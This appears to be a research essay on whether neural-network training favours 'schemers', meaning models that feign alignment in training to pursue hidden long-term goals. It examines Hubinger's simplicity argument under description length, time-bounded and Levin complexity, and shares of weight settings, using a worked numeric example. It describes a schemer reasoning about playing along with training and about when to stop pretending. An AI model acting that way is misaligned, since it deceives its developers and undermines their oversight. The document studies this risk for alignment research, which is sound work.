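# Time-bounded, Levin and circuit complexity as measures of simplicity for fixed-size neural networks

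## The simplicity argument for scheming and the measure it relies on

In AI safety research, a schemer is a model that does well in training because it has worked out that this serves some other, long-term goal. An aligned model does just as well because it pursues the goal its developers trained it for. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce schemers. One prominent argument that it will is that schemers can have very simple goals and training favours simple models. "Simple" here roughly means "has a short program", but a short program can still take a long time to run, while a neural network of fixed width and depth can do only a fixed amount of computation for each input. Other measures from theoretical computer science take computation into account. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity and Levin complexity consider a program's running time, while circuit size and circuit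 depth measure how many elementary operations a fixed circuit needs in total and in sequence, respectively. It is an open question whether schemers are still simpler under these measures, and whether training favours models that are simple by any of them.

### Choosing among models that score equally well

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The usual way to set the weights is stochastic gradient descent, which runs the network on samples of data, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In learning theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for philosophers, each setting of the weights is one model, and learning means finding a good one. A large network has many settings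 that fit the training data perfectly but disagree about inputs outside it. The learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it select one model over another that fits the data equally well.

For some simple models, the bias has an exact description. In linear regression with at least as many features as data points, many solutions fit the data without error. Stochastic gradient descent provably settles on the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, a result that Sterkenburg and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Zhang and others. For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, gives an example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A network is trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another kind, and then the colours are swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training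 data, but Hubinger says the network always learns colour. In a comment on the published talk, TurnTrout attributed such results more to how researchers crop the training images than to what is easy for a network to implement. Hubinger replied that data and inductive bias are both essential.

Training scores can't distinguish a schemer from an aligned model either, because the schemer plans to behave in training exactly as an aligned model does. Anyone who wants to predict which of them training will produce therefore has to look at the inductive bias.

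### Weights, activations and description length

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a language model, each forward pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The weights are the same in every forward pass, while the intermediate results, called activations, are recomputed each time and depend on the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program, the activations to the program's memory while it runs, and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it.

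The comparison is useful because it distinguishes information stored in a model's weights from information the model derives during the forward pass, using other things stored there. Similarly, a program that needs the digits of the square root of 2 can contain them, which takes space in the program, or calculate them, which takes running time.

Kolmogorov complexity counts only the space. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x, also known as its description length, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

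K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here p ranges over programs, |p| is the length of p in bits, and U is a general-purpose programming language or the computer that runs it. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant that depends on the two languages but not on x, because a program in one language can include a compiler for the other.

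The definition of K does not include running time. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, assume a computer with unlimited memory and require only that a program finishes. One of their examples is the number π, whose digits look random but can be generated by a short program. To print the first billion digits instead of the first thousand, the program needs only a larger number telling it when to stop, which is about 20 bits longer in binary. The program also has to do far more computation, but K counts only the extra bits.

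For a model, the measure applies to the function that maps the model's inputs to its outputs. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on the case for expecting schemers, Joe Carlsmith suggests imagining the network's algorithm rewritten in a language like Python and asking how long the program would have to be. Some critics object that length is not a property that can vary in a network with a fixed number of weights. The function has to cover all inputs, because a schemer and an aligned model produce the same outputs on the training inputs, and a description of those outputs would be the same length for both. The two models can differ in K only because they would behave differently on other inputs.

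### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger calls schemers "deceptively aligned" models, and the talk gives two separate cases for expecting them. The first has little to do with simplicity and assumes that the outcome of training depends heavily on the route it takes. The second assumes that training runs end up at much the same model whatever route they take, so that general properties of the finished algorithm decide which model that is. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the second assumption, and the simplicity argument relies on it. The argument has roughly the following steps.

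Premise 1: Schemers and aligned models score equally well in training, so inductive bias decides which of them training produces.

Premise 2 is that every candidate consists of a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal, and that the first two are essentially the same across candidates.

Premise 3: An aligned model's program has to specify the goal of training, and a more complicated goal takes more bits to specify.

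Premise 4: The program of a schemer has to specify only some long-term goal, and the simplest one there is will do.

Premise 5 is that a schemer works out while it runs what training rewards and that it should play along. This takes extra computation but does not make its program longer.

Premise 6: Other things equal, training favours the model with the shorter program.

Conclusion: If the goal of training is complicated enough, training favours a schemer.

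The first two premises depend on an assumption about how good training will become. Hubinger mentions an agent that learned to play a video game in which a gold coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Developers can fix this by moving the coin around, and Hubinger supposes that with enough variation, only models that fully understand the goal of training will do well. Such a model needs a good picture of the world (the world model) and a general way of finding actions that lead to a given result (the optimization procedure). Since every candidate needs both, they add the same length to each program, and any difference in length between two models comes from their goals. Hubinger offers this three-part division as a concrete picture from which to draw conclusions that may generalize, and does not claim that real networks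 divide so neatly.

As for the third premise, an aligned model can specify the goal of training in two ways. It can contain the whole goal, or it can contain a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever its world model identifies as, say, what the developers want. A pointer takes fewer bits, but in Hubinger's view it still takes some, because it must pick out the right thing in every situation that training covers. The talk's analogy is a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother. That rule is short and usually works, but it fails for a duckling raised by humans, and fixing it takes more bits.

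A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as getting paperclips, stamps or gold coins, because each gives it the same reason to score well in training, which is to be able to pursue that goal later. Its program therefore doesn't need to specify the goal of training, and stays the same length however complicated that goal becomes.

An audience member suggested to Hubinger that a schemer should be the more complex of the two, because it needs both its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that it "has to spend strictly more compute" but is not more complex. The model works out what to do in training anew in its activations, from its own goal and the world model, so the weights don't have to encode that conclusion.

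This answer is only as good as the measure it relies on. Under description length, anything a model can derive from parts it already has adds no bits, however many steps the derivation takes. K therefore counts the information about its goal that an aligned model stores in its program, but not the reasoning that a schemer uses instead. Hubinger grants that the schemer is slower, but K doesn't measure speed. Once premises 2 to 5 are in place, the only remaining comparison is between one particular goal, which may be complicated, and the simplest of an enormous number of goals, so the schemer wins almost by construction.

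### Where the premises are open to doubt

Even someone who accepts K as the right measure can dispute the premises. I think the most damaging objection is to the third.

To plan around training, a schemer has to represent what training rewards somewhere in its world model. Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, pointed out that an aligned model could make its goal a reference to that same representation, which would add about as much complexity as the schemer's reference to paperclips. Carlsmith similarly argues that nobody expects a schemer to lack concepts such as honesty or reward. The relevant quantity is the complexity added by turning a concept the model already has into a goal, a point Carlsmith credits to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a later work by Hubinger and others.

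This shrinks the schemer's advantage without obviously removing it. An aligned model must refer to one specific thing, whereas a schemer can use whichever long-term goal is easiest to refer to. Carlsmith accepts this but suspects that the remaining difference is very small. Published estimates of that difference, and of the resources the extra reasoning requires, vary considerably in what they count. The aligned model could even have the advantage, because if concepts that matter a lot during training become easier to refer to, the goal of training should be among the easiest.

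Carlsmith also doubts the fifth premise. A schemer has to reason about the value of a good score and about when to stop pretending to be aligned, which an aligned model doesn't need to do. That reasoning might require extra code as well as extra running time. How much this matters depends on the optimization procedure. A general planner that can work out that buying flour helps with baking bread needs no special routine to work out that good scores help with a later goal. But if the network is a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to its own kind of problem, it may well need additional ones for scheming, and each bit they take reduces the schemer's simplicity advantage by one bit.

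The argument's conclusion also depends on the goal of training being complicated. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and others, treats predicting the next token as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If that is the goal of training, a schemer's goal would be little or no simpler. Carlsmith also draws out an odd-looking consequence of the argument. If training selects hard for simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal of all, perhaps maximizing hydrogen, even when training was about gold coins and never involved hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored.

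### A running example

An example with invented numbers helps show how each measure affects the argument. The aligned model needs 60 bits to specify its goal and runs for 10,000 steps to produce an output. The schemer needs 20 bits for its goal and runs for 10,010 steps. It uses the last 10 steps for extra reasoning, in which it concludes from its own goal that it should play along and checks whether that conclusion still holds. In keeping with Hubinger's premises, the two models share a world model and an optimization procedure, and the extra reasoning adds nothing to the schemer's program.

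| | Bits for the goal | Steps per output | K, leaving out the shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 60 | 10,000 | 60 bits |
| Schemer | 20 | 10,010 | 20 bits |

Let S be the length of the shared parts. Then K is S + 60 bits for the aligned model and S + 20 bits for the schemer, so the schemer is simpler by 40 bits. The difference would still be 40 bits if the schemer's extra reasoning took ten million steps.

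How much 40 bits matter depends on how strongly training favours short programs. Suppose, as an idealization, that the probability that training produces a model is proportional to 2^-K, so each additional bit halves it. The schemer is then 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as the aligned model. The number of possible schemers also matters. If there were 1,024 different schemer goals of 20 bits each, schemers as a group would be another 2^10 times as likely, which would increase their advantage from 40 bits to 50. Hubinger compares the two classes both by counting the models in each and by taking the simplest member of each, and treats the second method as a fair approximation to the first.

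The example stipulates its numbers partly because no program can compute K for arbitrary objects. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Most of the theory deals with ever longer strings, for which the constant separating two languages becomes negligible, but the constant matters more for a single object. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the difference between two languages can then be of any size, and Grünwald and Vitányi consider it not very meaningful to say only that an object has complexity b. A lead of 40 bits could vanish or change sign in another language, so the example uses one language throughout. Hubinger gives no figure for the real gap, and says only that it matters a great deal whether it is nearer to 10 bits or to 10,000.

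The following sections score the same two models under measures that also charge for the 10 extra steps.

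## What a fixed-size network holds constant

Developers choose a neural network's width, depth and number of weights before training starts. From then on, every forward pass performs the same number of multiplications and additions, whatever values the weights take. Penalizing a schemer for 10 extra steps only makes sense if some candidates take fewer steps than others, and within one network none do. If the two models in the running example were settings of the same network, they would take equally long to run, so it is fair to ask whether measures of program length or running time can distinguish them at all.

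### The exchange between Belrose and Hubinger

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, raised this objection in a 2024 debate with Hubinger. The debate began with a post, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), arguing against the idea that schemers are likely because there are so many possible ones. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning predicts that networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions fail on the remaining problems, yet real networks learn to add.

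Hubinger answered in the comments that this counts the wrong things. Many programs implement the same function, because adding comments or other code that does nothing to the shortest program gives another program for that function. A simple function leaves more room for such padding, so more programs implement it. Belrose replied that she knew of no mathematics behind the counting argument for scheming, only informal comparisons. Hubinger pointed to a simple formulation in one of his comments, but agreed that people had written up little good formal analysis.

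Belrose then argued that deep learning searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, not over Turing machines (the idealized computers of the theory) or circuits of varying length. She concluded that Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors are all inapplicable. Each is a kind of prior, meaning probabilities assigned before any data come in. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs, speed priors give less weight to programs or circuits that need more computation, and circuit priors favour small circuits.

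Hubinger called it "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and said he usually does. Belrose asked which formalism he meant and wanted to see an example, such as a version of Solomonoff induction in which all programs have the same length, or a circuit prior in which all circuits have the same size.

A resource can still matter in several ways when every candidate has the same amount of it. It can set a hard limit, it can force a trade-off because whatever is used for one purpose is unavailable for another, or it can affect how many of the possible weight settings produce a given function.

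### Hard caps and opportunity costs

A hard cap is the simplest case. If a computation doesn't fit in the network, no setting of the weights performs it, so training can't find it. Computations that do fit aren't penalized for being close to the limit. Suppose the network in the running example has room for 10,500 steps. Both models fit, and their running times give no reason to prefer either. If it had room for only 10,005 steps, the schemer wouldn't fit, and its 40-bit advantage in description length wouldn't matter.

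In an argument of this type, Belrose and Pope describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, and suspect that the chains of if-then reasoning involved in scheming would be hard to implement in a shallow network. This would be evidence against scheming within a single forward pass, but a language model can spread its reasoning over many passes by writing it out. The cap on computation also loosens as networks grow. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* concludes that larger networks should be more biased towards simplicity, because they have room for algorithms that are simple but slow.

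Even when a network has room for the extra reasoning, the weights and layers a schemer uses to work out why it should play along are not available for the task. If that lowers its score, training selects against it directly, and the first premise of Hubinger's argument, that schemers and aligned models score equally well, is false. The size of the loss depends on how much spare capacity the network has. The schemer's 10 extra steps are about a thousandth of its computation. If the network has idle layers, these steps don't lower the score. If it is full, they displace the least useful thousandth of the computation, and the score falls by whatever that was contributing. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith judged that the extra cognition scheming requires matters more than the simpler goals it allows, though he didn't quantify either.

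Belrose and Pope also apply the idea of opportunity cost to the planner itself. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that keeping a general planner separate from its goal uses a lot of capacity, because the network has to hold information irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it. This is a good reason to doubt that training produces planners with interchangeable goals. But it doesn't favour the aligned model in the running example over the other model, because both have the same planner. If Millidge is right, a network of specialized habits has an advantage over both.

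### Counting weight settings

The remaining effect is less obvious, and it is the one that answers Belrose's request. Suppose a network stores all its weights in B bits, so that there are 2^B possible settings. Suppose also that fixing k of those bits at particular values is enough to make the network compute some function f, whatever the other B − k bits are. Call the k bits pinned and the others free. The free bits have 2^(B−k) combinations, and every one of them gives a network that computes f. Therefore:

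share of settings that compute f ≥ 2^(B−k) / 2^B = 2^−k

With 10 bits in all, at least 128 of the 1,024 settings compute a function that pins 3 bits, and at least 16 compute one that pins 6. Each further pinned bit halves the guaranteed share. The total B cancels out, so the guaranteed share is the same in a larger network if k is unchanged. The actual share may be larger because very different settings may also compute f. For example, swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes the weights but not the function.

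This looks like the idealization in the previous section, where a model's probability was proportional to 2^−K, but the preference for simplicity is no longer an assumption. All settings count equally and every candidate has the same size. Simple functions are more probable because they leave more bits free.

The same calculation works for programs. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) gives every program of exactly T bits the same probability, 2^−T. The programs run on a computer with limited memory that stops each one after t steps. If a program of C bits is enough for some job, the remaining T − C bits can take any value, so at least a fraction 2^−C of the programs do that job. A learner that starts from these equal probabilities and updates them on data still favours short programs. Its total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that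 program's description length.

This is a version of Solomonoff induction with programs of one fixed length, which is what Belrose asked to see. Bushnaq expects essentially nothing in this part of the derivation to be new. Hubinger's point about adding comments to a program already contained the main idea.

The share also gives a description length. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) defines the information content of a set of weight settings as the logarithm of one over the probability that a random draw lands in it. Counting the weights overstates this quantity when many settings do the same job. To describe a member of the set, one can draw settings from a random number generator with a known seed until one lands in the set, then write down the number of draws. If the set has a share of 2^−k, that number takes at most about k + 10 bits with more than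 99.9% probability.

Real weights are closer to continuous, and developers usually draw their starting values from a bell curve rather than a uniform distribution. Neither fact changes the argument much. Pinning a weight then means confining it to a small range, and the number of bits this takes is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of that range. For continuous weights, Bushnaq measures the share of weight-space volume in which the network's outputs match a reference function's, within some tolerance, on every possible input. The match must cover every possible input, as it must for description length, because schemers and aligned models differ only outside the training inputs.

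### Switching off the unused part

The derivation requires that the free bits not disturb the output. Programs usually meet this condition because the computer never reads what comes after the end of the program. But a network uses all its weights in every forward pass, and a neuron with random weights sends noise to the neurons it connects to. Blocking that noise requires pinning some bits.

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) study networks in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. They ask how often a random wide network computes the same function as a given narrow one. With a single hidden layer, the wide network can copy the narrow one in a few of its neurons and give every other hidden neuron an outgoing weight of zero. Those other neurons then don't affect the output, so their incoming weights can have any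 value. For d₀ inputs, one output, d₁ hidden neurons in the wide network and d₁* in the narrow one, the share of wide networks that compute the narrow network's function is at least Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁).

For example, suppose both networks have 100 inputs and use 8 bits per weight, and the narrow network has 10 hidden neurons while the wide one has 1,000. The wide network has 101,000 weights, or 808,000 bits, but implementing the narrow network's function in it requires fixing only 16,000 of those bits. Of these, 7,920 switch off the 990 unused neurons, so the 99,000 weights leading into those neurons can take any value.

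In deeper networks, an unused neuron connects to many neurons in the next layer, so switching it off one connection at a time takes more bits. Buzaglo and colleagues show that it takes few bits again if each neuron has a scale factor, as in several common designs. Fixing the scale factor and the bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) at zero then switches off the neuron, however many connections it has, provided that the activation function maps zero to zero. Similarly, if one scale factor multiplies the output of a whole block of layers and the network adds that output to a running total, fixing that factor at zero switches off the entire block, which takes 8 bits if each weight is stored in 8 bits.

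It is less clear how well this carries over to language models. Buzaglo and colleagues expect similar results for attention layers with redundant parts, but only without layer normalization, a rescaling step that most language models include. Bushnaq tried to show that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can store and run a program using one bit of weights per bit of program. Making the unused weights harmless at every possible value proved difficult, and the construction still needed more than one bit of weights per bit of program.

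An earlier sketch by Bushnaq, *Proof idea* (2025), uses large negative biases to switch off neurons that store nothing. This fails if the weights leading into such a neuron are large enough to overcome the bias, so those weights are not completely free to vary. The number of parameter bits needed for each bit of program also grew with the width of the network. Bushnaq thought it should be possible to reduce this number to one, but had no proof.

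### The running example by share of settings

Suppose for the moment that each bit of a goal pins exactly one bit of the weights. Let S now be the number of bits that the shared world model and optimization procedure pin. The aligned model pins S + 60 bits, including any needed to keep unused parts of the network quiet. The schemer pins S + 20 + r bits, where r is the number of further bits that its extra reasoning pins. If the aligned model must pin 8 bits to switch off the block that the schemer uses for that reasoning, the schemer doesn't need to pin those bits, which lowers r by 8.

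Treating the guaranteed shares as the actual ones, the schemer's share divided by the aligned model's is

2^−(S+20+r) / 2^−(S+60) = 2^(40−r)

| Further bits pinned by the extra reasoning (r) | Schemer's share relative to the aligned model's |
|---|---|
| 0 | about a trillion times as large |
| 10 | about a billion times as large |
| 40 | equal |
| 60 | about a millionth |

The schemer keeps its advantage only if r is below 40 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is the size of five weights, which isn't much room if the extra reasoning needs weights of its own.

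The threshold of 40 bits holds only if each bit of goal pins one bit of weights. If a network stored goals as inefficiently as Bushnaq's constructions store programs, and each bit of goal pinned three bits of weights, the schemer could use up to 120 bits for its reasoning. The 40-bit gap in description length therefore doesn't directly give a gap in pinned bits, even if we accept all of Hubinger's premises.

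Running time doesn't appear in the ratio. The layers that the aligned model doesn't use still multiply their inputs by zero, which takes as long as multiplying them by any other number. So in a network with room for both models, the difference between 10,000 and 10,010 steps doesn't affect their shares. The difference doesn't affect description length either, but a fixed-size network also limits how many steps a computation can take, which description length does not.

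One weakness of the calculation is that 2^−k is only a lower bound on a model's share of the settings. Either model might have many more settings than its pinned bits guarantee, so the one with the smaller guarantee could have the larger share. A closely related question is whether choosing uniformly among circuits up to a certain size amounts to preferring simple circuits, as the corresponding choice among programs does. Hänni lists this question as open, as far as he knows, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* (Bushnaq, Hänni and Vaintrob, 2024), a published discussion between the three researchers. His initial sense was that the answer could be no unless one sets the problem up carefully.

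### How much of Belrose's objection survives

The objection looks weakest when applied to Solomonoff induction. Giving every program the same length doesn't remove the preference for short descriptions, because a shorter program can be padded to that length in more ways. For circuits, Buzaglo and colleagues partly answer the objection by showing that random wide networks favour functions that a narrow network can compute. Their result doesn't establish a general preference for small circuits, and Hänni's question is still open.

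Belrose is largely right about speed priors. A prior that lowers probability slightly for each additional step can't distinguish between candidates that all take the same number of steps. Computation can still matter because it is capped, or because computation used for one purpose is unavailable for another. Extra reasoning can also lower a candidate's probability if it requires particular weight values, by an amount that depends on how many bits of the weights it fixes rather than how long it takes. Ten steps that use existing machinery could therefore leave the probability unchanged, even if ten steps that need ten separate sets of weights would lower it a lot.

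The two sides were also closer than the tone of the thread suggests. Belrose accepts one notion of simplicity as relevant to deep learning: the probability that a network computes a given function when its weights are drawn at random, as at the start of training. Hubinger wrote that he would be very happy to run counting arguments over the actual parameter space of networks, but that nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively. They still disagree about how probable schemers are by this measure. Belrose expects the probability to be low, because random networks tend to compute functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. In the terms used here, she expects that switch to pin many bits, which is a claim about r, and nobody has a figure for r.

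Measuring it directly looks very hard. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method for estimating the share of weight settings that behave almost like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing such a setting is about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. A simple version of the estimator typically falls short of the true share by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved version does better, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close it comes. The schemer's 40-bit lead is only about 12 orders of magnitude, and even Hubinger's upper figure of 10,000 bits is only about 3,000 orders of magnitude.

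### Gradient descent doesn't draw at random

Even exact shares would give the right probabilities only for a learner that draws weight settings at random until one fits the data. Buzaglo and colleagues call this procedure "Guess and Check", and prove that it usually generalizes well when there are many more training examples than bits that the target function fixes. Gradient descent instead starts from one random setting and improves it in small steps. Experiments with small networks suggest that the two procedures often favour similar functions, but in some known cases they favour different ones.

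Dmitry Vaintrob brought up such a case in the discussion with Bushnaq and Hänni. In the parity problem, the input is n bits, and the correct answer depends on whether an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are ones. Naming the subset takes only n bits, and linear algebra can find it from a modest number of examples. But a guess that includes all but one of the right bits does no better than chance on random inputs, which gives gradient descent almost no signal. Vaintrob concluded that a solution needs a learning path from a generic starting point, and that the solution with the largest share often has none. Bushnaq agreed, and said his own account of deep learning, as an approximation to Solomonoff induction that takes little compute, was a simplified toy story.

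Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't pick weight settings exactly in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data. A variant of gradient descent with suitable added noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They endorse a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending up in one low-error region of weight space instead of another is proportional to the region's share. If schemers and aligned models occupy separate regions, that would be enough to make the ratio 2^(40−r) informative. Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as broadly consistent with this family of hypotheses, and say that confirming or refuting any specific version will take more research.

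The parity problem suggests that, for schemers, how the extra reasoning develops could matter as much as how many bits it fixes. A model that has a simple long-term goal but hasn't yet worked out why it should cooperate with training has no reason to score well. If half of that reasoning is no better than none, gradient descent may never produce the whole, however large the share of weight settings that give a schemer. But if the model already has a general planner, the reasoning may come with it, and training wouldn't have to pass through a stage where partial reasoning brings no benefit. Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes that the path training takes makes little difference to the result, and we can't test that assumption by counting weight settings.

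## Time-bounded complexity and Levin complexity

Bushnaq's derivation used a computer that stops every program after t steps. A job's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written K^t, is the length of the shortest program that finishes the job on such a computer. Levin complexity, written Kt, sets no time limit and instead adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. In the running example, Kt hardly penalizes a schemer's extra reasoning, and K^t penalizes it only if the limit falls within a window of ten steps.

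### Definitions

For a string x, the definitions in Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, come to this:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) prints x within t steps }

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : U(p) prints x within t steps }

The symbols p and U mean the same as in the definition of K. For K^t, we choose t in advance. For Kt, the minimum is over both t and p, so a program can run for any length of time, but each doubling of its running time adds one bit to the total. The brackets round the logarithm up to a whole number, though many authors omit the rounding. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 1984) uses natural logarithms for both length and time, which changes only the unit.

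K^t never increases as t grows, and it equals K once t is large enough for the shortest program to finish. Kt is the smallest value of K^t + ⌈log₂ t⌉ over all t. A computer can in principle calculate both measures, because it only has to run a finite number of programs for a finite time. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) derives an upper bound on Kt from a program that contains x and prints it. The program's length and running time are both about |x|, so Kt(x) is at most |x| + log₂ |x| plus a constant.

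A model has to produce outputs for many inputs. Goldberg and colleagues also define both measures for a string x given an input y, but that covers only one input, and a program could satisfy it by printing x whatever the input is. For a function f, the same program has to work on every input:

K^t(f) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = f(y) within t steps, for every input y }

Kt(f) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p, y) = f(y) within t steps, for every input y }

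In these versions, t is the running time on the slowest input. K^t matches a fixed-size network more closely than Levin complexity does, because a fixed size limits how much a model can compute but doesn't favor models that compute less. K^t is also the description length in Bushnaq's lower bound on the share of programs that perform a given task.

### Levin's universal search

Levin's logarithm comes from a method for solving problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as factoring a large number. In a short guide to algorithmic information theory, Hutter (2007) introduces the method with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster, you can alternate between them and stop when either finds a solution. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

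Universal search does the same with all programs. Because there are infinitely many, they can't all have equal shares of the time, so a program of length l gets a share of 2^−l. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares add up to at most one.

Suppose that a program of length l finds a solution in t steps. It runs for one step out of every 2^l, so the whole search takes about 2^l × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is

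log₂(2^l × t) = l + log₂ t

which is the quantity that Kt minimizes. Apart from the time spent on checking candidates, Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time that universal search needs. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps and a 10-bit program that runs for 1,048,576 steps both take the search about 2^30 steps, and both score 30.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that the search is as fast as the fastest program for the problem, except for a factor of 2^l, where l is that program's length. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem, so the search is optimal in theory. But for a program of only 100 bits the factor is about 10^30, and Hutter considers the method unusable in this form.

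The logarithm in Levin complexity comes from the time needed to find a program by trying them all, not the time needed to run it afterwards. If a learner worked like universal search, it would make sense to treat one extra bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of running time. Gradient descent doesn't go through programs in the order universal search does, so Levin's derivation gives no reason to expect the same trade-off.

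### A short program with an enormous running time

For many objects, K and Kt are close. For example, the running time of the short program for the first billion digits of π adds only a few dozen bits to Kt. The two measures differ greatly only when the short program is extremely slow.

To construct such a case, we can run every program shorter than 1,000 bits for 2^1000 steps and record what each one prints. There are 2^1000 − 1 of these programs and 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, so at least one string is missing from the outputs. Let x be the first missing string in alphabetical order.

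This recipe for finding x is itself a short program. If it takes 200 bits, then K(x) is at most 200, but the recipe has to simulate about 2^1000 programs for 2^1000 steps each, or about 2^2000 steps in total. The obvious alternative is a program that contains x and prints it.

| | Length in bits | Steps | Length plus log₂ of steps | Length plus one bit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 200 | about 2^2000 | about 2,200 | about 2^2000 |
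| Printing x directly | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 | about 2,000 |

The recipe scores much lower than direct printing under K but higher under Kt, where no program can do much better than direct printing. A program of 1,000 bits or more scores at least 1,000 bits from its length alone, while every shorter program that prints x takes more than 2^1000 steps and so scores over 1,000 bits from its time alone. K^t depends on the time limit. It is about 1,000 for any limit between the time it takes to print x directly and 2^1000 steps, and it drops to 200 or less once the limit is long enough for the recipe to finish.

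A schemer's reasoning within a forward pass can't be anywhere near this slow. If a network has room for N steps, the time term in Kt is at most log₂ N. The previous section's network has room for 10,500 steps, so the limit is 13.4 bits. If a schemer fits into this network and its program is 40 bits shorter than the aligned model's, it has a lower Kt even if it uses every available step and the aligned model uses only one. In a network with room for a trillion steps, the time term can't exceed 40 bits.

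### Scoring the running example

In the running example, the aligned model needs 60 bits for its goal and runs for 10,000 steps, while the schemer needs 20 bits and runs for 10,010 steps. S is again the length of the parts they share. For simplicity, we assume that no other program for either function scores better than the one given.

| Measure | Aligned model | Schemer | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
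| K | S + 60 | S + 20 | Schemer, by 40 bits |
| K^t, with t from 10,000 to 10,009 | S + 60 | doesn't finish | Aligned model |
| K^t, with t of 10,010 or more | S + 60 | S + 20 | Schemer, by 40 bits |
| Kt, without rounding | S + 73.288 | S + 33.289 | Schemer, by 39.999 bits |
| Length plus 1 bit per step | S + 10,060 | S + 10,030 | Schemer, by 30 bits |
| Length plus 5 bits per step | S + 50,060 | S + 50,070 | Aligned model, by 10 bits |

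K^t works like the hard cap in the previous section. Only the ten limits from 10,000 to 10,009 favour the aligned model, and there is no particular reason for a network's capacity to fall in that range.

Even in that window, the aligned model's win depends on the schemer having no faster program. Instead of working out each time that it should play along, a schemer could store that conclusion, though it would then no longer check whether the conclusion still holds. If storing it took 15 bits, the schemer's program would be S + 35 bits long, still 25 bits shorter than the aligned model's. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, similarly argues that a schemer with memory can save what it has worked out about the training goal and then needs only the time to look it up.

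Under Kt, the schemer's 10 extra steps add log₂(10,010 / 10,000) = log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. If we round up the logarithms as Goldberg and colleagues do, the time term is 14 bits for both models and the extra steps add nothing. The schemer's Kt would stay below the aligned model's unless the schemer ran about 2^40 times as long, which is roughly 10^16 steps.

The increase is so small because the logarithm makes it depend on the ratio of the two running times, not their difference. If the rest of the model took T steps, 10 extra steps would add log₂(1 + 10/T) bits, roughly 14.4/T when T is large. That is 1 bit when T is 10 and about 0.000014 bits when T is a million. So the more computation the task itself takes, the fewer bits a fixed amount of extra reasoning adds to a schemer's complexity.

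A linear charge works differently, because each step costs the same number of bits, c, however many others there are. The schemer's lead is then

(60 + 10,000c) − (20 + 10,010c) = 40 − 10c

and the aligned model wins once c exceeds 4. Complexity theorists already use a measure with a linear charge, which they write KT, with a capital T. As *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) defines it, KT(x) is the length of a description of x plus the number of steps that suffice to work out any single bit of x from that description. If we write a function's outputs as one long string, the position of a bit plays the part of the input, so KT charges one bit for each step the function takes on its slowest input. The schemer would still be ahead by 30 bits.

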